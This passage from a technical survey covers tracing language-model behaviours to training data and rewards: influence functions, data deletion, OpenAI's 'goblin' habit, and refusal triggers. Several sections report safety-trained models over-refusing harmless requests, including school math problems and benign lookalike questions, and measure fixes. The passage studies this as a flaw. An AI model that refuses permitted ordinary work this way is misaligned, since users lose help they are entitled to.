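Early tests on chat models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with harmless examples. This raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to over 90%. They then used three influence methods to rank the training examples by their influence on new harmful answers, and checked whether the top-ranked example was one of the 20. It was at least 92.5% of the time for all three methods when half the training data was harmful, but only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time when about 8% was.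 For example, one method ranked a training example about recycling paper as the most influential on an answer about insider trading.

A simpler method, which compares the model's activations on the two texts, was right 97.7% of the time. However, any method that finds similar text can do well on this test, because Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones. For the request "Give step-by-step instructions on how to commit insider trading", the simpler method's top match began "Give step-by-step instructions for how to steal". Both requests are harmful, but they also share most of their opening words, so the match doesn't show which similarity mattered. Li and colleagues also used cruder approximations of the curvature than EK-FAC.

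Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues compared EK-FAC with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (June 2026). They used both methods to rank 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts paired with the model's answers. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. That is well above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance, but most of the influential documents were not among the best word matches.

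When Anders and colleagues left out the curvature, the overlap fell to 1%, so the better approximation agreed *more* with word search. This fits the two-weight example if the correction brings out rare, distinctive words, but they didn't test that explanation.

The agreement was also lopsided. Of the word search's top 100 documents, 34% ranked in the top 1,000 by influence, while only 28% of the top 100 by influence ranked in the word search's top 1,000. Influence scores separated the word search's top documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83, but word search scores separated the most influential documents from random ones with an AUC of only 0.63. An auditor who uses a quick word search to shortlist examples before computing influence may therefore lose many of the influential ones. Auditors may still want to shortlist because computing influence for a single prompt took about an hour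 on 16 graphics processors.

How the most influential training texts resemble a model's output seems to depend on the model's size. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which estimates influence differently, found that the most influential texts for a small model shared many tokens with the output. It also reports that Grosse and colleagues (2023) found the same in small models, but more abstract similarities in larger ones.

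None of these comparisons shows which ranking is right. To find out, researchers have to retrain, as Sindlinger and colleagues did in November 2026. They trained some small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference on those questions, so a good attribution method should find them.

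The results varied a lot by type of question. For sentences like "There are few cars", where only some words of quantity sound right, 86% of the best influence method's top ten examples contained the pattern. The figure was 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods. Word search found a correct example every time for the reflexives, but did worse than the best influence method on two of the other three grammatical patterns and on facts.

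The retrieved examples also tended to contain the same words as the test sentences. Among correct examples for reflexives, fewer than 3% illustrated the rule with a different word from the one in the test sentence. The figure was about 30% for words such as "anymore" and "at all", which normally need a negative. Word overlap was thus a large part of what influence picked up, although grammatical rules about particular words are bound to exaggerate its role.

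Tracing results for facts are harder to interpret. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top examples for the model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered that model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so models evidently learn many facts from partial evidence. A sentence that mentions only Paris may therefore have helped and belong among the top examples. Similarly, each refused request that contains a harmless phrase could help make that phrase a refusal trigger, without any single example accounting for the effect.

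For some patterns, an example's influence on the right sentence was not enough, so Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted its influence on a wrong sentence. An auditor of refusals could similarly set $f$ to the log-probability of a refusal that begins "I cannot" minus that of the same refusal beginning "I am unable". The effect of the shared rationale would largely cancel out, leaving examples that favor one opening over the other. To find what makes the model refuse at all, the auditor could compare a refusal with a helpful answer to the same request.

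### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting examples

If an example supports a behavior, changing the example should change the behavior. Luo and colleagues (not the team that made *LLMSurgeon*) tested this in September 2026 by retraining four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data by their influence on abstention, a model's refusal to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They then changed 1,600 of them (2.5%) at either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

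In one experiment they deleted the examples, and in another they doubled their weight, which is the closest practical equivalent of what an influence function measures. Both had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. In a third experiment they kept the requests but replaced the answers with short statements saying that the model couldn't answer, drawn from a pool of 80 templates. This worked much better. OLMo2-7B originally abstained on 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. That rose to 59.7% when they rewrote the examples with the highest scores and 63.3% when they rewrote those with the lowest, but only to 50.2% when they rewrote random examples.

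They repeated the experiment on safety refusals with OLMo2-7B, using 100 refusal templates that mention safety rules or harmful content. The table shows the results for the examples with the highest influence scores and for random ones. Higher benchmark scores are better. HarmBench and WildJailbreak, two collections of harmful requests, measure safe behavior, while XSTest is meant to reveal over-refusal.

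| Change to 1,600 examples | Selection | HarmBench | WildJailbreak (harmful) | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Influence | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.806 | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Weight doubled | Influence | 0.816 | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 0.853 | 0.793 | 0.524 |
| Answers replaced with refusals | Influence | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.252 |
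| Answers replaced with refusals | Random | 0.844 | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | Influence | 0.416 | 0.334 | 0.252 |
| Answers replaced with compliance | Random | 0.631 | 0.346 | 0.444 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples weakened refusal on the two harmful sets slightly less than deleting random ones did. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples should have strengthened refusal but slightly weakened it. Because both results contradict the ranking, it is poor evidence that those examples caused the model's refusals.

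Rewriting had large effects, but influence explains only part of them. Teaching the model to comply on random examples lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346, almost as low as the 0.334 reached with influential ones, though the gap was wide on HarmBench. Influence made a clearer difference when the new answers were refusals, but the gain came with a fall on XSTest from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues interpret this fall as over-refusal, but that can't fully explain it, because teaching the model to comply lowered the XSTest score to the same figure.

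It is also unclear how much the influential examples resemble the target behavior in meaning and how much in wording. For an unanswerable question whose target answer began "I cannot provide a reliable answer", one supportive example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Its answer began "I cannot provide a social security number". But an example at the opposite end of the ranking shares no stock phrase with the target. It gave a fluent answer to a muddled question about music, where saying "I don't know" would have been reasonable. Luo and colleagues compared influence with eight other ways to select examples, but not with a word search.

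These results are useful to a developer who wants to change a model. Influence scores identify requests where a new answer will have a large effect. Rankings from OLMo2-1B also worked for the three larger models, which would save a lot of computing. The results are less useful to an auditor who wants to explain a model's existing behavior. If a hundred examples all teach the same refusal, each may be a good place to intervene even if the model would have learned the refusal without it.

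*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) reports the same difficulty with a specific phrase. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and looked for habits it had acquired, including telling users "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples contained similar wording. They scored every example with EK-FAC and several other methods, deleted the highest-scoring 10%, and retrained the model. The retrained model used the phrase just as much. For this and most other habits, removing random examples generally worked as well as removing the selected ones.

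The phrase may have come from an earlier training stage. Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 that had already been trained on Tulu 3 data, from which the developers also drew part of the later fine-tuning set. When they started from a version without that stage, deletion worked somewhat better for this phrase. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of these habits, though not to the same degree, which suggests that the fine-tuning examples weren't needed for many of them. Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning switches the model into an assistant role it had already learned, along with that role's habits.

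Refusal was the exception. Deleting the selected examples reduced it more than deleting random ones, and training on coding problems alone didn't produce it. Refusal came back when the researchers trained on the coding problems plus examples selected for their connection to refusal. These results are much better causal evidence than a score because they show the effects of both removing and adding selected examples.

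Luo and colleagues may have had weaker results from deletion because they deleted only 2.5% of the data, chosen with EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee deleted 10% or 25% and did best with two other selection methods, a classifier trained on activations and a language model that read and graded each example. Safety examples may be so interchangeable that a developer has to remove most of them before refusal declines. An auditor should therefore identify all the examples that could teach a refusal and test them as a group.

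Influence scores also did poorly in a test where Rosser and Lee knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and used each method to pick out the 6,000 risky ones. The language model's picks were 97.3% correct and EK-FAC's were 70.8% correct, compared with about 50% for random selection. After training on the whole mixture, 18.7% of a model's answers to test questions were misaligned. Retraining without EK-FAC's picks lowered the rate only to 12.2%, not much better than the 13.9% after random removal. Retraining without the language model's picks lowered it to zero. An auditor with the training data should try reading it, or having a model read it, before computing influence scores.

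### Refusal in Llama-3.2-3B

Auditors may also want to know which feature of a request a training example taught the model to react to. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to identify this feature by attributing changes in a simple stand-in for the model to training examples.

They started from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they split into 12,288 features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding patterns that people can interpret. They kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless requests, such as one that responds to requests for violent scenes. Let $X$ hold the values of these features for a set of prompts, and $Y$ the log-probability that the model starts its reply with "I can't". A linear fit with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients gives

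$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each coefficient in $W$ shows whether a feature predicts refusal or compliance. The researchers then took one training step separately on each of 200 examples, measured the changes in $X$ and $Y$, and calculated the resulting change in $W$. Half of the examples were refusals of harmful requests, taken from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, and half were helpful answers to harmless requests.

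In one training example, the response to "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" is a refusal. As expected, this example made the violent-scene feature a stronger predictor of refusal. It also strengthened the link to refusal for a feature that responds to descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and shifted a feature for copyright questions toward compliance. If these shifts are real, one refusal can change how the model responds to requests that have almost nothing to do with it.

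The stand-in is a poor model of the real one. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted whether the real model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0%. It did better relative to guessing on harmful requests alone, scoring 63.9% on a set where guessing would score 50%. Even so, an explanation of how an example changes the stand-in may not apply to the real model.

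The measure of refusal causes a second problem. Habibi and colleagues measured refusal as the probability of "I can't", and they deliberately put "I can't provide this." in front of every refusal in the training examples to match that measure. Training on any of these refusals therefore teaches the model the exact words they measured. An example could score highly by teaching the phrase, whether or not it taught the model anything about harm. To separate learning the phrase from learning about harm, the researchers could begin the training answers with "I am unable to provide this" and have a judge decide whether the model's full replies are refusals.

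They did use such a judge in a later test, where they fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and then again without those that seemed to affect the wrong features.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Share of refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
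| Flagged examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The examples evidently taught refusal and not just a phrase, since the share of harmful requests refused rose from 74% to 97%. They also caused a lot of over-refusal. Removing examples after human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine of the 200 test prompts. Automatic removal gained only one prompt, so the human review may account for most of the improvement. Habibi and colleagues did not test removing random examples, which could also have helped simply by leaving fewer refusals in the data. They acknowledge this and describe the test as preliminary.

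### Words that raters prefer

All these methods assume that there is an example to find. Preference training and reinforcement learning can make a word common without one.

An auditor can still look for examples in the human preference comparisons used to train a reward model. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* uses influence functions to find harmful examples in a dataset of summary ratings. Removing them and retraining the reward model improved its accuracy by 1.5%. This small gain in accuracy doesn't show that anyone can trace a word a chat model uses unusually often to particular ratings.

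Tracing a word's overuse to individual ratings would be difficult because each rating contributes so little. The word "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words between the two Llama models that Juzek and Ward compared, yet their raters only slightly preferred abstracts with more words of this kind. Juzek and Ward also chose pairs of abstracts that differed greatly in such words, so the words would decide fewer ratings between ordinary pairs of answers.

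The comparison identifies words that distinguish the model's writing from people's. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, all but one were also more common in its output than in the original human-written abstracts. However, the words with the largest increases include "radar" and "theanine", a compound found in tea. Raters are unlikely to reward these words, so some increases must have other causes.

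To recreate the conditions of preference training, Juzek and Ward recruited raters from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire there. They excluded nearly half of the raters, mostly for failing attention checks. A developer could test whether such preferences caused the increase by training one model on its real preference data and another on a version in which the preferred and rejected answers contain these words equally often.

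The same uncertainty applies to longer patterns. Chat models often use emphatic self-correction, in which a sentence rejects one description and replaces it with a stronger one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes this pattern to preference training but acknowledges that this is an inference from the research on single words. The paper compares human text with the output of instruction-tuned models but doesn't compare the models before and after preference training.

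### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest case of a word traced to a reward comes from OpenAI's investigation of its own models. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

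The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this but not why the habit was growing from version to version, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets.

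A reward can do this without anyone having written a rule about goblins. In the common version of reinforcement learning described earlier, each answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x$ gets an advantage $\hat A_i$, and training moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so rewarding a well-graded answer makes every word in it more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the grade. Suppose two of eight answers mention a goblin and score 0.8, while the other six score 0.6. The advantages are 1.73 for the goblin answers and −0.58 for the rest. If the goblin answers scored only 0.61, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A slight preference can therefore have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equally good. OpenAI's account doesn't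 describe its algorithm, so this example only illustrates how a word can spread this way.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some subjects lead to both more goblins and higher scores, but it doesn't show whether the reward favored the word itself or the style around it. Playful answers probably contain more goblins, and the reward was meant to favor playful answers. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in finished answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. Either kind of reward would make the word more common, so the difference hardly matters for explaining how it spread.

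The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found that the use of words like "goblin" increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the other. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have given stronger evidence, because some other part of the training could have raised both rates. Still, transfer is the natural explanation, since the same weights produce the answers in both conditions.

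The habit then got into the training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that seemed to be part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The reward had made the habit more common in the model's answers, and the next model learned it directly from the answers that were reused.

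OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. The increase fits the explanation that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from the recycled examples, though OpenAI did not retrain the model without them to check.

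An outsider could have noticed much of this, including the rise from one version to the next and the concentration in one personality, but only someone with OpenAI's records could have found the reward. Membership inference or an influence function applied to GPT-5.5 might well have pointed to the fine-tuning examples with goblins in them. Those examples may have strengthened the habit, but an auditor who stopped there would have missed that they reproduced a habit the reward had started.

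A distinctive word in a model's output can originate in training rewards rather than in a dataset. For example, if a reward for sounding caring slightly favored refusals that mention a victim's savings, the model could learn to mention them. To trace such a phrase, a developer can check whether it appeared in an earlier model's outputs before it appeared in the fine-tuning data, and whether the people or model that wrote the fine-tuning examples copied it from those outputs. The developer can also compare the reward scores of refusals to the same request with and without the phrase.

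## Finding the words and formats that trigger refusal

Some cues that make a model refuse don't show in its output, so an auditor has to find them by changing the request and checking whether the model still refuses.

### Overt harm cues in test sets

An overt harm cue is a word or phrase with an openly harmful or sensitive meaning. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for these cues in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. They made word clouds of the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Some of the phrases are harmful in themselves, such as "commit identity theft". Others, such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", use ordinary words and sound harmful only in context. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with bad intentions rarely state them so openly.

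The word clouds don't show what share of the requests contain such a cue, and there is no word cloud of ordinary requests for comparison. The evidence on duplication is firmer. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests in each dataset and counted a request as a duplicate if it was similar enough to at least one other. They did the same with samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems.

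| Dataset | Duplicates at a similarity of 0.85 | Duplicates in a GSM8K sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | about 89% | about 6% |
| HarmBench | 16% | 3.5% |

At a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests still had a near-duplicate. These figures don't measure repeated wording alone, because two requests can also score highly by describing the same crime. HarmBench also consists of harmful requests but has far fewer near-duplicates, so the subject alone doesn't explain AdvBench's repetitiveness.

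Golchin and Wetter found that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the requests contain no overt harm cues. A high refusal rate on AdvBench is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Repetition in training sets

A model learns its cues from training data, which may share few requests with test sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a search of one safety training corpus for requests from three test sets. The corpus contained only two of AdvBench's 520 requests and three of XSTest's 200 harmful requests, but 196 of 1,000 from BeaverTails. Training and test requests can still share phrases, such as "without getting caught", even when few whole requests match.

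Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured repetition in training data directly. They compared about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 answers to ordinary requests. One measure divides the number of distinct pairs of neighboring words by the total number of pairs. For example, two copies of "I cannot help with that" contain eight pairs but only four distinct ones, so the ratio is 0.5.

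| Answers from | Distinct word pairs | Distinct words per 50-token stretch |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.048 | 0.672 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.152 | 0.637 |
| Tulu 3, safety | 0.103 | 0.659 |
| Tulu 3, general | 0.205 | 0.753 |

The ratio of distinct pairs tends to fall as the amount of text grows, so a dataset with longer answers can score lower without being more repetitive. The right-hand column avoids this by using stretches of equal length. The safety answers are still less varied on that measure, but the gap is much smaller and WildJailbreak is no longer the most repetitive set. The paper's abstract gives 0.048 as the figure for safety data in general, but that figure is for WildJailbreak alone.

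Safety training answers are therefore repetitive, at least in these three datasets. Liu and colleagues describe the requests as diverse, but they didn't measure them separately. It is unclear how often training requests contain the overt harm cues so common in AdvBench.

### Changing one cue at a time

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is a matched edit. The auditor changes the cue, keeps the meaning of the request the same, and compares the refusal rates. If $r(x)$ is the share of sampled answers to request $x$ that are refusals, and $x_i'$ is the edited version of request $x_i$, the effect of the cue over $N$ pairs is

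$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(x_i)-r(x_i')\right]$$

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses "Can you help me write a letter to my landlord?" in 30 of 100 samples and "Write a letter to my landlord" in 5 of 100. For this pair, adding "Can you help me" raises the refusal rate by 25 percentage points.

Any edit might change the result a little, so the auditor also needs a control edit, such as replacing "landlord" with "building manager". To test whether safety training created the cue, the auditor can calculate $\Delta$ before and after that training and take the difference. Without the earlier model, the auditor can tell only that the cue affects refusal now.

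In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters on requests from the hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful. When a model refused a request, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. They chose the word by deleting words and measuring the effect on a pattern of activations linked to refusal.

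Replacing a word that had a large effect on the activations with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little effect changed refusal by at most two points. This is good causal evidence that single words affect refusal. But the models normally refused these requests, so even with a drop of 28 points, one word doesn't explain many of the refusals. Language models wrote the synonyms and checked their meaning without human annotators, so some of the edits may have made the request slightly milder.

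Phrases can also trigger refusal. In 57 cases the cue was a phrase such as "what steps", and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points when Zhang and colleagues deleted it. This evidence is weaker than the synonym results because deleting a phrase changes the request.

Adding a word can also change the apparent meaning of a request, so a refusal is not necessarily a reaction to the word alone. The researchers took harmless requests that one model almost never refused and appended words strongly linked to refusal. The model's refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

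Zhang and colleagues also ranked tens of thousands of words by how far each pushed a model's activations toward refusal. The rankings differed between models, and their correlation with the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B ranged from 0.36 for a model from another company to 0.76 for a larger Qwen model. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. Such a ranking might serve as a fingerprint of a model family, but the researchers stress that their experiments don't show that safety training caused the models' sensitivity to these words. To test this, they suggest repeating the ranking at several points during training.

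### Refusal triggers and the filing cabinet

Xue and colleagues did the safety training themselves, so they could compare models before and after it. In March 2026, they reported how the training affected the models' responses to harmless requests that resembled the training data.

One of their training requests asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts and keep the rest, which produced a question about how to "access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three paraphrases of this version, each less similar to it than the last. The closest keeps all the objects and actions, the next can drop one detail, such as "legally", and the most distant can drop several. In this example, the most distant paraphrase was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from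 an office environment".

The researchers started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything. They trained it either on refusals alone or on refusals mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often each model refused the harmless versions.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
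| Harmful parts removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details can be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals provides almost no information about specific cues, because a model that refused every request would produce nearly the same results.

For the model trained on the mixture, rewording the requests lowered refusal by less than one point, so the model was not relying on the exact wording. It may have been reacting to objects and actions that survive a paraphrase, such as getting documents out of a cabinet. Refusal fell substantially, to 45.4%, only when the paraphrases lost content. Those paraphrases changed the meaning as well as the words, so we can't tell from this drop which cue mattered.

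A refusal rate of 45.4% is very high for a vague question about office documents, so the model may have become quick to refuse in general. To check, the researchers could have made harmless versions of harmful requests from outside the training set. If the model refused those just as often, the particular training requests would explain little of the refusal rate.

Xue and colleagues also found evidence in the activations of a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals. Activations for the refusal triggers were closer to those for everyday requests the model refused than to those for everyday requests it answered. However, the researchers measured activations at the end of each request, when they may already have reflected the coming refusal. Since the model refused nearly all the triggers too, the similarity might come from the refusal alone. Comparing the requests' activations in the model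 before safety training would avoid this problem.

### Why refusal spreads to similar requests

Training a model to refuse one request can make it refuse others that never appeared in the training data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain this with an approximation for a single training step. They consider only the first token of the answer, since the rest of a refusal depends heavily on how it starts. After a step of size $\eta$ on request $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens after another request $x'$ change by about

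$$-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

$G$ describes how the training example pushes on the scores the model gives each token. $K$ measures how much a weight change that alters the scores after $x$ also alters those after $x'$. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Only $K$ depends on both requests, so it determines how much of the refusal carries over.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting its answer with a refusal to each of three prompts: a burglary request, a harmless question about a filing cabinet and a request for a soup recipe. Each training step on the burglary request raises the log-probability of refusing it this way by 0.10. If 80% of the increase carries over to the filing cabinet question and 10% to the soup request, 30 steps raise the three log-probabilities by 3.0, 2.4 and 0.3. The chances of refusal become about 20%, 11% and 1.3%, so the model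 refuses the filing cabinet question more often even though it was never trained on one.

Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. $K$ was high between the harmful requests and the harmless ones that sound harmful, and it hardly changed during safety training. They conclude that the base model already treats these two kinds of request as similar, so training it to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse the harmless ones that resemble them. If so, a refusal cue may come from pretraining as much as from the safety data.

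However, the high similarity between the harmful requests and the lookalikes could partly reflect the style of XSTest, because both came from that dataset, while the ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The lookalikes were also more similar to the ordinary requests than the ordinary requests were to each other, which is hard to explain by apparent harm alone.

The researchers then trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless requests that resembled them, and the finished models refused 21% to 34% of the harmless XSTest requests. Partway through training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%. That figure is rough because it adds up the probabilities of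 a list of refusal openings that includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so it counts some refusals twice.

If similarity causes refusals to spread to harmless requests, reducing it should help. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed apart the activations for harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes. They compared this with adding the same lookalikes, paired with helpful answers, to the safety training data. The table gives the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests that each model answered, and the share of each model's responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe.

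| Model | Answered: standard training | Answered: lookalikes added | Answered: activations separated first | Safe: standard training | Safe: activations separated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Separating the activations clearly worked better than adding examples, with little loss of safety. It also lowered $K$ between harmful requests and lookalikes, as expected if the explanation is right. But the lower $K$ may not have caused the improvement, because the extra stage also taught the models to tell the two kinds of request apart. A judge model chose the two larger models' answers over those of their standard versions only about 46% of the time, which suggests some loss of quality.

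### Repairing refusal with matched examples

Xue and colleagues tried a simpler fix, replacing about 22,000 generic training examples from Alpaca with 248 harmless ones built from the refusal triggers and paired with helpful answers. If over-refusal comes from particular harmless wording, a few examples with that wording should help more than many generic ones.

These are the refusal rates on harmless requests for the uncensored Llama 3 model:

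| Test set | Before training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K, school math | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K, database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Average | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% |

The paper's table shows that refusal with the matched examples was still higher than before training on all five test sets, although the text describes it as lower. For a Qwen2.5 model, refusal was higher on four sets and unchanged at zero on school math. The matched examples still removed about two-thirds of the refusals, with roughly 1% as many harmless examples. Average compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.5% to 4.4%, compared with 83% before training.

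The results with generic examples are strange, however. School math problems contain nothing like a burglary, so a model that refuses 95.8% of them isn't reacting to specific cues. Lu and colleagues used a broadly similar method on Llama-3-8B, and their model refused 41% of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 99.9% here. The two teams started from different versions of the model and used different proportions of refusals, but the generic examples here still seem to have done unusually badly, which makes the repair look more impressive.

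Reinforcement learning gives more convincing evidence that matching matters, because the Llama 3 model trained this way on generic examples didn't refuse everything. It refused none of the math problems but 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard subset, as one would expect from a model that reacts to alarming words or topics. Matched examples lowered the OR-Bench figure to 57.1% and refusal of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 67% to 18%. They also reduced safety more here, with average compliance on harmful requests rising from 2.8% to 13.3%.

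The harmless examples apparently have to match the harmful requests in the training data closely. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the paraphrases that could drop one detail, the supervised model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, nearly as many as with generic examples. This might also explain why adding lookalikes did so little for two of Lu and colleagues' models, since those lookalikes came from XSTest and weren't based on the harmful requests in the training data.

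An auditor with access to the training set can test for refusal triggers by writing harmless versions of a sample of harmful training requests and measuring how often the model refuses them. Influence scores could help choose the sample, but the auditor still needs a matched edit to show that a particular phrase matters.

### Refusal statements and rationales

The format of the answers in the training data also affects which requests a model refuses. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the answers. They mixed these examples with 1,024 ordinary ones and used the mixture to train base models, which had no earlier chat training to complicate the comparison.

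The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, after each kind of training, complied with the harmless requests in XSTest, which sound harmful, and the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct.

| Training answers to harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 3% |
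| Refusal statement after the rationale | 60% | 4% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Moving the refusal statement from the start of the answer to the end raised compliance with harmless requests by 21 points, even though the answers had nearly the same content. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and a model can associate it with any feature that harmful requests share.

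Using 15 different refusal statements also helped, restoring half of the compliance lost with a single style. So the uniform wording accounts for a good part of that loss, though not all of it.

Naming the requested act in the rationale probably works because it ties the answer to the request. A generic rationale such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal" could follow almost any harmful request, unlike "Counterfeiting money is illegal", which fits only a few. With generic rationales, compliance with harmless requests was 66%.

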